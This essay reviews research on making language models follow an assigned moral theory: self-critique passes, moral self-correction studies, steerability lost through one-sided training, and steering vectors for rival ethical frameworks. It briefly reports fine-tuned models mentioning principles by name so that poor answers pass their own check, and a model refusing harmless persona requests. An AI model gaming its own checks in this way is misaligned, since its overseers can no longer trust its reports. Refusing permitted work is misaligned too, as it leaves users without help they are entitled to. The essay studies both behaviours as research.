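Nothing now supports the verdict, so the model has to test the maxim, "I will lie to a patient whenever the truth would hurt her." If every doctor acted on it, patients would stop believing good news and the lie would no longer work. In the revised answer, the doctor must not say the son is alive, but she may ask whether the patient wants to hear about him now, and then tell her gently.

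The last step matters most because a pass that only deleted the sentence about pain would still permit the lie, with a vaguer defence. The third row also shows why a list of forbidden words isn't enough, since a Kantian can care about what the patient wants.

### From training method to second pass

Critique and revision became well known through Constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic introduced in 2022 and that Del Pinal and colleagues later used. The critique took place during training, so the finished model answered users directly.

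Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, ran three experiments to test whether trained models could avoid harmful answers when told to. They found that models could, starting at about 22 billion parameters, and that the ability usually improved with size and with reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) later found the ability below that threshold, in a model with 3.8 billion parameters.

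*Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) moved the whole procedure to inference time. The model sees a list of principles, drafts an answer and rates the draft from 1 to 5 on each principle. If any rating is below 3, the model writes a critique and a revision. Otherwise, it keeps the draft. The researchers think this works for the reason given above, that models are better at identifying violations than at avoiding them.

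They tested it on 500 provocative prompts with a list of twelve principles and another 500 with a list of ten. The principles were deliberately unusual, such as avoiding a human-centred view or including a historical parallel from a non-Western context. GPT-4.1 judged how often the answers violated a principle, in percent:

| Model | Twelve principles: draft | After the pass | Ten principles: draft | After the pass |
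|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 7.7 | 3.5 | 10.4 | 2.0 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 47.3 | 13.3 | 16.9 | 6.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.0 | 2.9 | 13.8 | 7.7 |

The prompt for the drafts already included the principles, so these gains are beyond what the instruction alone achieved. With the twelve principles, the procedure used five times as many tokens as a single answer from GPT-4.1 mini. But some of the principles are easy to check, such as whether an answer contains a historical parallel. A welfare argument that uses the word "dignity" is harder to find.

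### What changes when a model corrects itself

Guangliang Liu and colleagues have studied moral self-correction in a series of papers, mostly on small models. Their main tests are BBQ, a set of questions that invite a stereotyped answer when the correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, and RealToxicity, in which the model must continue a text without using toxic language. In most of this work, the model gets only a general instruction, such as not to rely on stereotypes, repeated in each round.

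*On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Liu, Mao et al., 2025) found that scores improve over repeated rounds of self-correction and then settle. On BBQ, the model (Zephyr 7B) did best in the first round, and later rounds changed nothing. On toxic text, its scores took about six rounds to settle. The first-round instruction is part of the original question, before the model has drafted anything. The whole gain on BBQ therefore came from a stronger instruction, and only the toxicity result is evidence that revision itself helps.

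Liu, Mao and colleagues (2024) call self-correction superficial in *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality*. They used a probe to measure how toxic the activations of Mistral 7B looked, on a scale from 0 to 2. In the later layers, the best value with self-correction was about 0.98 and the worst value was 1.03, so the activations barely changed while the wording improved. They also read the revisions for 300 prompts. In 87% of them, the model revised its answer in a similar way, typically keeping the toxic phrase and adding milder text after it. For example, one answer reported that the goalkeeper Hope Solo had called the Swedish team "a bunch of cowards", and the next version repeated this and added that many people found the remark insensitive.

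The activation result is hard to interpret, because a model has to represent an insult to object to it. On a bias test, an instruction that contained the correct answer raised accuracy to 100% but did not eliminate the bias measured in the activations. The Solo example is also poor, since reporting an insult isn't the same as making it. But the tendency to add without removing would defeat the Kantian pass, because the model would put a sentence about maxims after the argument from the patient's pain and leave that argument in place.

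Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models*, reasoned that a model with an innate ability to correct itself should know which of its own answers is better. They showed Mistral 7B two of its responses from the same series of revisions and asked which was less toxic. It chose correctly less often than the revisions had reduced toxicity. On BBQ, they asked the model which social group the stereotype was about. Including the self-correction rounds in the prompt lowered its accuracy for four of six kinds of bias. The toxicity comparison may be too strict, because two late revisions can be almost identical, but that problem doesn't affect the BBQ result.

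Correcting an answer and diagnosing it may be separate skills. In *Discourse Heuristics For Paradoxically Moral Self-Correction* (2025), Liu, Qi and colleagues took the cases where a model had successfully corrected itself and asked it, yes or no, whether a text stereotyped a given group. The model was right in only 63% to 67% of these cases. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on short texts that described a situation, gave a biased answer and named the stereotype. The table shows accuracy in percent.

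| Stereotype | Correction: before | After | Diagnosis: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 89.1 | 81.5 | 62.3 | 66.8 |
| Age | 84.1 | 64.9 | 61.1 | 68.7 |
| Nationality | 90.7 | 93.0 | 63.3 | 60.3 |

In all three categories, one skill improved while the other got worse. This is some evidence against the view that a model that can identify a fault can also fix it. It is weaker evidence against the four-step pass, because that pass makes the model write down its diagnosis and revise from it, which these correction tests didn't require.

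In *Learning to Diagnose and Correct Moral Errors in Large Language Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) train models directly in both skills. Their examples for implicit bias identify the actions in a reply, the consequences of those actions and the moral values at stake, then reach a judgement before deciding what to revise. They report better diagnosis and correction in models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, including on tasks unlike the training data. A Kantian critic couldn't use these steps unchanged, because considering consequences before reaching a judgement would invite the reasons the critic is supposed to remove. The critic would have to examine the maxim behind the action instead.

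### A critic with the same defaults

Nearly all of this work corrects answers toward common default values, since it removes stereotypes and insults that developers already want an assistant to avoid. A Kantian pass sometimes has to correct answers away from those values, for example by removing a kind lie. The same weights produce both the draft and the critique, so a lie that gets into the draft may also get through the critique.

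The critic can also damage a good answer. Suppose the first draft had been that the doctor may not lie. A model that tends to favour compassionate advice might criticise this as cold and neglectful of the patient's dignity, then revise it to permit a gentle lie. The pass would then have introduced leakage.

Whether the pass helps depends on how often each thing happens. Let $p$ be the share of drafts that leak, $d$ the share of leaking drafts that the pass repairs, and $f$ the share of faithful drafts that it spoils. The share that leaks afterwards is

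$$p' = p(1-d) + (1-p)f,$$

so the pass reduces leakage only if $pd > (1-p)f$. Say 20% of drafts leak and the pass repairs half of them. If it spoils 10% of the faithful drafts, leakage falls only from 20% to 18%. If it spoils 15%, leakage rises to 22%. The better the first instruction works, the fewer false alarms the critic can afford.

Bell and colleagues built the rating step into *Reflect* partly because needless revision can make a good answer worse. They also tried a more elaborate critique procedure on principles of honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness, which GPT-4.1 mini already followed. Violations rose from 0.27% to 0.60% after one round, probably from four ratings in 1,500 to nine. That difference is too small to show that the critique caused the increase.

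Two studies provide some evidence of what happens when the standard opposes the model's defaults. Bell and colleagues replaced the principle of harmlessness with one of harmfulness. The answers became more combative, but their average harmlessness fell only from 4.95 to 4.68 out of 5, and the model still didn't comply with the truly harmful requests. The drafts were written under the same principle, so it isn't clear whether the resistance arose in the drafting or the critique. Zephyr 7B was easier to shift. When Liu and colleagues inserted immoral instructions in rounds 2, 5 and 8, its activations immediately became more toxic, even after several rounds of moral instructions. A self-critique pass can therefore move answers away from conventional values when instructed to, at least in some models. Forbidding a kind lie is also a much milder demand than requiring harm, so a well-trained assistant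 might accept it more readily.

Sometimes the prompt itself contains the default. The revision template in *Beyond Preferences* (2026) tells the model to use only the critique it has been given, and then to address that critique "while refusing unsafe requests". The template was written for safety training, where that instruction makes sense. In a Kantian pass, the same instruction would give the model a second standard to satisfy.

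Nobody appears to have tested a self-critique pass at answer time against an assigned moral theory. The most direct evidence is a single printed example from the training data of Del Pinal and colleagues, in which three rounds of critique removed an absolute rule from a supposedly consequentialist answer.

Self-critique did little in the nearest test with a persona. Shin, Lee and Lim (2026), in *Controlling and Assessing Appropriate Persona Use in LLM-based Dialogue Generation*, studied models that mention facts about their assigned character whether or not those facts fit the conversation. When Llama 3.1 criticised and revised its replies, its overuse score fell only from 0.917 to 0.913 on one dataset and from 0.861 to 0.848 on another. Activation steering lowered the scores to 0.743 and 0.722. The study tested persona facts rather than moral values, and overuse is the opposite of leakage.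 It is closer to playing Kant as a caricature, which a critic might also fail to notice.

### Other critics, rubrics and training

One remedy is to have a different model write the critique. In the innateness study, Liu and colleagues had DeepSeek's chat model comment on Mistral 7B's answers without supplying the answer. This beat Mistral's self-correction on all twelve tasks. On age stereotypes, the outside critic raised accuracy from 87.0% to 98.8%, but Mistral did slightly better (99.3%) when it reasoned step by step with no outside critic. When Mistral had both its own reasoning and the feedback, it tended to follow the reasoning, and on toxic text the combination did worse than feedback alone. For a Kantian answer, the second model also needs different defaults from the first, because two assistants trained to give kind, sensible advice may well make the same mistake.

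A theory-specific rubric takes fewer resources. It should ask questions that direct the critic to the fault, such as "Which sentence would have to change if the lie prevented no pain?", because "Is this answer Kantian?" makes the critic rely on its own idea of Kant. The rubric should also list things that are not faults, such as an unwelcome verdict, and allow the critic to leave the draft alone. However, adding detail has limited benefit. On the bias test in *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality*, a more specific instruction raised accuracy only from 63.3% to 64.2%. The large improvement came when the instruction gave away the answer, which a Kantian rubric can't do for a new dilemma.

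The last option is to train on the revised answers. Bell and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on 1,664 of them, and its average score rose from 1.68 to 4.60 out of 5 with no principles in the prompt. This makes the principles part of the model's default behavior, which doesn't suit a user who wants to switch theories. The trained models could also do worse when they critiqued and revised their answers again. The researchers suspect that these models had learned to mention the principles by name, which let poor answers pass the models' own check. A model that had learned to write "maxim" and "dignity" could pass a Kantian critique in the same way.

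Training the critique itself avoids tying the model to one set of principles. Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, gave five models a different random selection of principles with each training prompt and rewarded revisions that improved on the draft. On principles the models had never seen, a judge preferred their answers to those from a prompted critique in 67% to 87% of comparisons. Part of the advantage came from revising more often, as the trained models revised over 90% of the time. When both methods revised, the trained models' answers were preferred in 55% to 83% of comparisons, and for two of the five models the lead was within the margin of error.

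One of their safety tests suggests that critique training can make a model less faithful to its assigned principles. The researchers gave a model principles that told it to rely on stereotypes and to pick a person even when the question didn't specify who was meant. Without the critique training, the model mostly complied. With it, the model answered "unknown" 98.2% of the time. The trained model seems to have retreated to "unknown" regardless of its principles. When the question did specify who was meant, it was right only 10.8% of the time, and only 5.4% under principles that told it to avoid stereotypes. The result therefore may not show a critic overruling its assigned standard in favour of its defaults.

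Researchers should measure how often a critic repairs and spoils answers before training on its revisions. Philosophers could write two Kantian answers to each dilemma, one that is faithful but reaches an uncomfortable verdict and one that leaks, and researchers could run the pass on both, unlabelled. The share of leaks repaired would give $d$, and the share of faithful answers spoiled would give $f$. Having a second model critique the same drafts, with and without the rubric, would show which remedy lowers $f$ without also lowering $d$.

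## Whether the model cannot find the framework's answer or declines to give it

Self-critique can correct an answer that departs from the assigned theory only if the model can tell what the theory requires. Suppose a user asks for a Kantian answer and the model says it is permissible to lie to a murderer about where his intended victim is. The model may be unable to work out what Kant's theory implies here, or it may be able to and give its usual advice anyway. Both failures could produce the same answer, but they need different remedies. Training examples, a full definition or an outside critic could supply missing knowledge, but more knowledge won't help if the model's default outweighs the user's request.

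In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) call it a "can't" failure when the model cannot find the framework's answer and a "won't" failure when it declines to give it. They ran the most direct test of which one occurs, but they tested cultural values rather than ethical theories.

### Training a model towards one side

The study separates two effects of training. Default collapse means a model's answers concentrate on one perspective when the prompt doesn't ask for any. Steerability loss means instructions to take another perspective work less well. A model can have the first problem without the second. For example, an assistant might suggest meat recipes by default but stop when the user mentions being vegan.

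The questions came from CDEval, a set of 2,953 everyday decisions with two options each. They cover six dimensions on which the psychologist Geert Hofstede compared national cultures: acceptance of hierarchy, individualism, avoidance of uncertainty, competitiveness, long-term thinking and indulgence. The two options express opposite poles of one dimension. For example, one question is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open.

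The researchers trained one copy of a model towards each pole of each dimension, which makes twelve runs. They used supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, preference training on GPT-4.1 mini, and reinforcement learning with a learned reward model on Llama-3.1. They tested the models on questions kept out of training, which included all those about work and family and a third of the rest.

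Three tests used the same questions and options. In the default test, the model was asked what it would do. In the steering test, it was given one pole as a principle and told to follow it without exception, even against its own recommendation. In the recognition test, it was given the principle and asked only which option fits it better. A question counts as steerable if the model follows both poles when told to, and as recognised if it matches both principles to the right options. A model that always picks the same option therefore scores zero on both measures, while random guessing would score about 25%.

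The researchers also removed the options and had the models answer in their own words. A judge model rated these answers from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral and 7 is full agreement with the trained pole for default answers or the requested pole for steered answers. The table shows Llama-3.1's average ratings on held-out questions. The last column shows the results of recognition tuning, a repair the researchers tried afterwards.

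| Measure | Before training | After one-sided training | After recognition tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the trained pole by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows both poles when told to | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises both poles | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Default answers in its own words | 4.00 | 6.09 | 5.44 |
| Steered answers in its own words | 6.28 | 5.85 | 6.63 |

Steerability fell early in training. After 48 updates, about a tenth of the way through the first pass over the data, the model followed both poles on only 27% of questions. The loss extended to new topics, with the final models steerable on about 1% of the work and family questions. GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma-4 also showed a growing default and falling steerability.

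### How a small preference becomes a default

Reinforcement learning usually balances two aims, earning reward and staying close to the original model. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ with reward $r(x,y)$, the best balance is

$$\pi^\star(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{base}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y')}}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the original model, and $\beta$, the inverse temperature, sets how far training can move away from it. If answers from one perspective receive $\Delta$ more reward than answers from the other, training multiplies the odds of that perspective by $e^{\beta\Delta}$.

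Suppose a model recommends a kind lie in 20% of its answers and honesty in the rest, so the odds of the lie are 1 to 4. If the lie's reward is 0.5 higher and $\beta$ is 10, a factor of $e^5$, or about 148, raises the odds to 37 to 1, and the model then recommends the lie in 97% of its answers. If the reward were only 0.01 higher, the share would rise from 20% to 22%.

Disagreement among raters may not stop a model from choosing the majority's answer almost every time. Dierking and colleagues reversed a quarter of the preference labels to simulate 25% of raters favouring the other pole. The reward model still sided with the majority on nearly every question, and at the highest $\beta$ the trained model chose the majority's pole 93% of the time, about as often as with unanimous labels (92%). The reward gaps shrank to 0.01 or less only when they reversed 45% of the labels, and even then the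 trained model's rate of choosing the majority's pole reached 70%. If three quarters of raters preferred the kind lie, a model could recommend it almost every time.

The formula describes the endpoint of ideal training, and real runs can differ greatly from it. At a $\beta$ of 10, the models chose the trained pole only 57% of the time on average. The reward model for accepting hierarchy had a typical gap of 0.42, which should have multiplied the odds by about 67, yet the model trained on it still favored the egalitarian side. Either the original odds against hierarchy were more than about 67 to 1, or training stopped well short of the optimum.

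The formula also concerns prompts that name no perspective, so it can't explain why a model stops following prompts that do name one. In the preference-training runs, the default collapsed almost completely at every setting, but steerability stayed above 80% at the weakest setting and fell below 25% at the strongest. At the weakest setting, then, the model had a firm default and could still usually leave it on request. In the reinforcement learning runs, however, steerability in free-form answers fell with longer training and was lowest at some of the weakest values of $\beta$.

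The researchers propose stance-distribution matching to control the default. The developer chooses how often each perspective should appear, a judge model places sampled answers on the seven-point scale, and training penalises the model when the overall mix departs from the target. In theory, the ideal solution changes only how often each perspective appears, and the answers within each perspective remain as ordinary reward training would make them. In two trial runs, the mix moved closer to its target on one dimension, but reward training still produced a strong default on another. The researchers didn't test whether these models followed instructions better, and a better mix of unprompted answers doesn't guarantee that.

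### What the recognition test shows

When a trained model failed to follow the opposing pole, it usually failed to recognise that pole's answer as well. The two abilities declined together, and across the training checkpoints steering rarely succeeded on questions where the model didn't recognise the answer. The researchers conclude that most of the loss in steering coincided with these "can't" failures. A smaller group of questions showed the "won't" pattern, in which the model recognised the pole's answer but didn't choose it. Judging by the averages, that group made up about 10% of questions or more for the final Llama-3.1 models.

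They then tried to repair recognition directly by training the collapsed Llama-3.1 models only on recognition questions with the correct answers, covering both poles. After a small number of updates, recognition and steerability had both risen from near zero to over 90%, though the training included no instructions to adopt a view. The default mostly remained. In ten of the twelve runs, the model still chose the trained pole on at least 92% of questions. The exceptions were the runs trained towards competitiveness (74%) and short-term thinking (35%).

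The models may have kept the ability to tell which option fits a principle. Recognition fell to 11%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so the models weren't simply unsure which option was right. They must often have chosen the same option whichever principle the prompt stated. One-sided training had rewarded them for choosing between similar options without any principle to consult, and that habit may have carried over to the recognition test. A model with this habit would fail the test even if it still knew what each principle implied.

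The free-form answers support this reading. After 1,314 updates, the models chose the trained option under both steering instructions on almost every question. But when they had to argue for the opposing pole in their own words, their average score fell only from 6.28 before training to 4.89, which was still on the requested side of neutral. A model that had lost the knowledge of what the opposing view implied couldn't have argued for it at all. The speed of the repair also suggests that the knowledge was still there.

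Recognition isn't necessary for following an instruction either. Before training, Llama-3.1 followed both poles on 88% of questions but recognised both on only 76%, so it must have followed both on at least half of the questions where it failed to recognise both. The gap was wider when the researchers repeated the experiment with American survey questions, using the majority views of very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans as the poles. The untrained model followed both groups on 46% of the political questions and recognised both on 13%. One-sided training lowered the share it followed to 31% but raised the share it recognised to 33%. Recognition tuning still brought both to about 65%.

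What did recognition tuning restore, then? The recognition and steering prompts both state a principle, repeat the question and ask for A or B. Dierking and colleagues acknowledge that training on one could improve the other simply because they are so similar, and that the recovery doesn't prove that lost recognition caused the lost steerability. The tuning may have taught the models to use the principle in the prompt again. The improvement in free-form answers, where the prompt is worded quite differently, shows that the models learned more than a multiple-choice trick. (That average leaves out malformed answers, which were common in a few of the runs.)

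To separate these explanations, researchers could take a model that has collapsed towards individualism and tune it only on recognition questions about uncertainty. If it then follows collectivist instructions again, it has relearned to use a stated principle, since the tuning taught it nothing about collectivism. If it doesn't, the lost knowledge was specific to that value.

### Signs of each cause in released models

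Steerability loss also occurs in released assistants, not only in models deliberately given one-sided training. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the term in-context steerability, compared three assistant models with their pretrained-only versions. The tasks included predicting a particular person's survey answers from a few earlier ones. Assistant training significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. On eight tests of general ability, it lowered accuracy in only 2 of 24 comparisons. The assistants could still use examples to show what they knew, but they were worse at using them to adopt another person's view.

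Sorensen and colleagues suggest one possible explanation, that assistant training creates expectations too strong for the examples to override, but they didn't test it. This would be closer to declining to give the answer than to failing to find it. Their tasks also give examples of a person's answers instead of naming a principle, so a model has to infer the perspective before it can adopt it.

*CLASH* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence of overriding. It collects 345 high-stakes dilemmas, such as a doctor deciding which patient gets a kidney, and describes characters who are drawn to two competing values but put one first. Models had to say whether the character would accept a given action. The more strongly a model favoured one value by default, the harder it was to steer towards the competing one, with a correlation of −0.243 across ten models. The correlation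 was much stronger for Qwen (−0.629) and Llama (−0.547), and not significant for Mistral, GPT-4o or Claude 3.5. A model could show this pattern because it declines to give the character's answer or because it cannot find it, since training that strengthens a default may also weaken the model's grasp of the alternative.

Lee and colleagues also found, more revealingly, that models did significantly worse when the prompt put them in the character's place than when it asked about the character from outside. The values and the dilemma were the same, so working out what the values implied was no harder. A plausible explanation is that the model's own preferences affect its answer more when it has to decide for itself. First-person prompts worked better, however, for steering models towards safety and away from self-esteem, where the model's own preference matched the instruction. Lee and colleagues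 attribute this exception to the emphasis on safety in training.

Sometimes, conversely, a model that seems unwilling to answer is actually unable to. Kabir (2025), in *When Models Refuse*, told Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B to answer political questions as a conservative. Gemma usually complied, but Llama often refused, particularly on contentious social topics. Steering vectors likewise made Gemma's answers more conservative but mostly increased refusals in Llama. Kabir then used sparse autoencoders to break the models' activations into separate features, and found that an average political statement activated 7.3 times as many features in Gemma as in Llama. Removing a small set of political features from Gemma made it refuse more often too.

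A model can refuse a harmless request because it lacks the means to answer, at least after somebody has removed them. It is less clear whether this is why Llama refuses. The two models needed different autoencoders, and Llama's was trained on the pretrained version rather than the assistant Kabir tested, so the feature counts aren't strictly comparable. Llama's safety training could also explain its refusals.

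### From cultural values to moral theories

All of this evidence concerns values and political views. Cultural values are also much simpler to apply than moral theories. If the principle is to respect hierarchy and the options are to defer to the team leader or to argue, finding the match takes almost no reasoning. A Kantian has to identify a maxim, test it and work out what follows. A model might recognise the faithful answer when shown it but be unable to produce it. Inability could therefore be more common for moral theories than for cultural values, especially for unfamiliar theories such as Gauthier's.

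Dierking and colleagues found existing moral datasets mostly unsuitable. Benchmarks such as ETHICS use common opinion to define whether an action is right, while others don't label each answer with the perspective it expresses.

*MoReBench* tests assigned theories but has no recognition test. Besides the final answers, Chiu and colleagues scored the reasoning that models write before answering. The average reasoning scores were 65.9 for Kantian deontology, 64.8 for act utilitarianism, 58.0 for virtue ethics and 56.7 for contractarianism. Neither these scores nor those for final answers show why a model fell short. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 27.9 on virtue ethics, against 74.7 for Qwen3-235B. A lack of knowledge about Aristotle seems an unlikely explanation, since Gemini was one of Google's strongest models at the time. For commercial models, the researchers usually had only a summary of the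 reasoning, which may have omitted much of it.

A proper test for moral theories could reuse the pairs of answers from the test of a critic, in which one answer is faithful to Kant's theory and the other compares harms in Kantian language. Researchers would ask the model which answer Kant's theory supports, and separately ask it to write a Kantian answer. The two prompts should share as little wording as possible. If the model picks the right answer from the pair but compares harms in the one it writes, it has overridden the request.

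The dilemmas should also vary in how far the theory's verdict departs from the model's default. Suppose the model applies the universal-law test correctly to a false promise, where Kant's verdict matches the default, but fails to apply it to a kind lie. Ignorance of the theory would be an unlikely explanation, because both cases use the same test.

### What each cause predicts for the remedies

If the model can't find the theory's answer, training on recognition questions should help, and the repair of Llama-3.1 suggests that it might do so without replacing the default. It would then take fewer resources than training on full Kantian analyses. If the model is overriding the request, it will already do well on the recognition questions, so training on them should change little. It would need practice at giving the requested answer when that differs from its own, as in the value-switching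 task that Zhang and colleagues used. *Spectrum Tuning* provides another form of this practice by training a model to predict answers from many different people and sources. On new multiple-choice tasks, its models matched the accuracy of the pretrained models in 10 of 15 comparisons, beat it in 3 and fell short in 2.

Steering should work best against overriding, because a vector can strengthen what a model already has but can't supply missing knowledge, as Bas and Novak argued. Where the knowledge is missing, the vector may only produce refusals, as it did in Llama. Contrastive decoding has the same limit. Researchers could use a probe to check for this knowledge. If the theory's verdict can be recovered from the activations while the written answer gives the default verdict, the model has the information and isn't using it. Dierking and colleagues measured only the models' outputs, so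 their study can't rule out that the collapsed models had unused information.

Self-critique depends most on whether the model cannot find the framework's answer or declines to give it, because a critic, like a model taking the recognition test, must judge whether an answer fits a stated principle. A model that recognises both sides on only 11% of questions could not reliably critique its own drafts, and it would fail on the requests where its default is strongest. It would need a critic with different training. A model that knows the framework's answer but overrides the request should do much better, since critique involves assessing an answer instead of giving advice. The results of Lee and colleagues suggest putting the question in the third person, for example by asking whether a Kantian philosopher could accept each reason in the draft.

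A critique pass could therefore help diagnose the failure even if nobody uses its revisions. If a model reliably identifies the welfare argument in a Kantian answer it has just written, it had the information it needed to leave that argument out.

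## Whether a steering vector delivers the framework it is named after

Steering can get a model to use its knowledge of Kant only if the steering vector is specific to Kant, and the usual way of building a vector doesn't ensure that. The vector is the difference between a model's activations under a Kantian instruction and under a neutral one. The Kantian instruction includes both a general request for an ethical framework and a specific request for Kant's, so the vector contains both differences. Adding it could therefore produce more ethical reasoning of every kind, including the welfare arguments that a Kantian answer should leave out.

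### A rival's vector as the control

Researchers usually compare a steering vector with random vectors of the same length. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random directions are almost perpendicular to any given vector, so outperforming them shows only that the vector has some effect of its own. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) gives an example from outside ethics. In Qwen, a vector meant to make the model perform a particular task had an effect of 0.544, compared with 0.175 for a random direction, but three non-random vectors of the same length had effects of 0.612 to 0.665. In Llama, the task's own vector had a much larger effect (0.824) than the strongest comparison vector (0.085).

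Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, applied a stricter control to a vector meant to reduce sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in Qwen3-14B. They swapped the two sides of randomly chosen training pairs and rebuilt the vector, repeating this 320 times. The original vector had a larger effect than all 320 random directions, but four of the rebuilt vectors had a larger effect than the original, so it missed the threshold they had set. Those four were similar in direction to the original, with cosines above 0.80. A control like this can contain much of the direction it is supposed to lack, which makes a failed comparison hard to interpret.

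For an ethical theory, the natural control is the vector for a rival theory. Xu and Sun use it in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, and call the method the competing-target test. They build a Kantian and a utilitarian vector in the same way from the same situations, then score every answer for both theories. A language model, Qwen3.5-27B, gives 0, 1 or 2 points on each of three criteria: whether the answer uses the theory's standard, whether it applies that standard to the situation, and whether the standard supports the conclusion. Dividing the total by six gives a score $Y$ between 0 and 1. If $v_t$ is the vector for theory $t$ and $v_{\bar t}$ the vector for its rival, the specificity is

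$$\text{Spec}(t) = Y_t(v_t) - Y_t(v_{\bar t}).$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that unsteered answers have a Kantian score of 0.50. The Kantian vector raises it to 0.62, the utilitarian vector raises it to 0.60, and a random vector leaves it at 0.50. The Kantian vector's score is only 0.02 higher than the utilitarian vector's, so nearly all of the improvement came from something that both vectors contain. Comparing the Kantian vector only with the random vector would show a gain of 0.12 and make it look successful.

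One vector might be stronger than the other. If the Kantian vector promoted every kind of ethical reasoning more strongly, it would raise both scores more, making Spec(K) too high and Spec(U) too low. Xu and Sun therefore report the average of Spec(K) and Spec(U), which cancels most of this error.

One extra point on one criterion raises a score by 1/6, and they set the smallest useful specificity at half of that, 1/12 or about 0.083. A noisy test can miss a real difference, so they required the one-sided 95% upper bound on the specificity to lie below 1/12 before treating the vectors as equivalent.

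### Instructions separated the theories and vectors did not

Xu and Sun used Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3.5-9B. They took situations from *MoReBench* and from MoralChoice, a set of scenarios with two possible actions, and used 64 of them to build the vectors. The neutral instruction asked for a decision and a concise explanation, and the framework instruction added the theory's name and its *MoReBench* definition. They computed vectors from the differences in activations at layer 20 in three ways: the average difference, the main direction along which the differences lay, and the weights of a classifier trained to tell the two instructions apart.

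On eight situations not used to build the vectors, the two instructions separated the theories by 0.74 to 0.98 points, depending on the model and on whether the instruction included the definition. The vectors moved both scores alike, and the separation was below 1/12 in all 18 configurations (three recipes at two strengths in each of three models). The researchers then repeated the test on 24 more situations with the average-difference vectors at the higher strength. The table shows the results for all 32 situations.

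| Model | Specificity of the instructions | Specificity of the vectors | Upper bound for the vectors | Both vectors gave the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.81 | 0.021 | 0.035 | 5% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.92 | 0.012 | 0.028 | 8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.012 | 33% |

The last column counts pairs of answers that matched word for word. In the first eight situations, nearly all of the matching answers from Llama and OLMo differed from the unsteered answer, so the two vectors had changed it in exactly the same way. In Qwen, most matched the unsteered answer too, which suggests that the steering was too weak to do much.

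One example from OLMo concerns a teacher who suspects a student of cheating and can either follow the school's policy or falsify evidence. Without steering, OLMo chose the policy because falsifying evidence is dishonest and could harm an innocent student. That answer scored 0.83 for both Kantian deontology and utilitarianism. When the instruction named Kantian deontology, the Kantian score rose to 1.00 and the utilitarian score fell to 0. With either vector, the answer kept most of its original wording, and both scores stayed at 0.83.

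The Kantian score had little room to rise in that case. The instruction mainly removed the harm-based reasons, which is what a user worried about leakage needs. Both steered answers kept the remark about harming an innocent student.

### What the two vectors share

Any two vectors can be split into the part they share and the part that separates them:

$$s = \frac{v_K + v_U}{2}, \qquad d = \frac{v_K - v_U}{2}.$$

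Then $v_K = s + d$ and $v_U = s - d$. If the two vectors have the same length and the cosine between them is $c$, then $s$ and $d$ are perpendicular, and their shares of each vector's squared length are

$$\frac{\lVert s\rVert^2}{\lVert v\rVert^2} = \frac{1+c}{2}, \qquad \frac{\lVert d\rVert^2}{\lVert v\rVert^2} = \frac{1-c}{2}.$$

At a cosine of 0.875, the shared component $s$ holds 93.75% of each vector's squared length and the component $d$, which distinguishes Kantian from utilitarian, holds 6.25%, so $d$ is a quarter as long as the full vector ($\sqrt{0.0625} = 0.25$). If the effect of a small push is proportional to its size, the Kantian and utilitarian vectors will have about a quarter of the framework-specific effect of an equally long push along $d$ alone. The measured cosines were 0.90 in Llama and Qwen and 0.85 in OLMo, which leaves 5% to 7.5% of the squared length for $d$.

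Xu and Sun argue that $s$ represents a request to apply some framework. To test this, they measured how activations changed when an instruction asked for an ethical framework without naming one. This change was closer in direction to $s$ than the change from adding a non-moral paragraph of the same length as the definitions was, so $s$ isn't just an effect of longer prompts. Instructions for virtue ethics, contractualism and contractarianism produced the same component. Steering with the non-moral paragraph's vector didn't change the scores for either theory.

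The shared part $s$ of the ethical vectors may not be specific to ethics. Vectors for an economic and a legal perspective also had a large shared part, whose cosine with $s$ was about 0.7. For vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone, the cosine was only 0.2 to 0.4. Much of $s$ seems to make the model analyse the question from a specified point of view, with little effect on which point of view it uses.

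But $s$ isn't neutral between the two theories. Added alone, it moved answers towards Kantian reasoning by a seventh to a third as much as an instruction did. Random vectors of the same length also moved answers that way, by about a tenth as much as an instruction, because they lowered the utilitarian score and left the Kantian one unchanged. OLMo was the only model in which $s$ clearly did more than a random vector. This shift makes a Kantian vector look better than it is and works against a utilitarian one, so a researcher who tested only the Kantian vector could easily have mistaken the shift for success.

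The tone vectors show that the test can be passed. Xu and Sun built them the same way, and the cosine between them was only 0.2 to 0.5. The table gives the specificity of each pair, averaged over eight situations. A vector's natural size is the average size of the change the instruction itself makes to the activations.

| Model | Theories, natural size | Theories, twice natural size | Tones, natural size | Tones, twice natural size |
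|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

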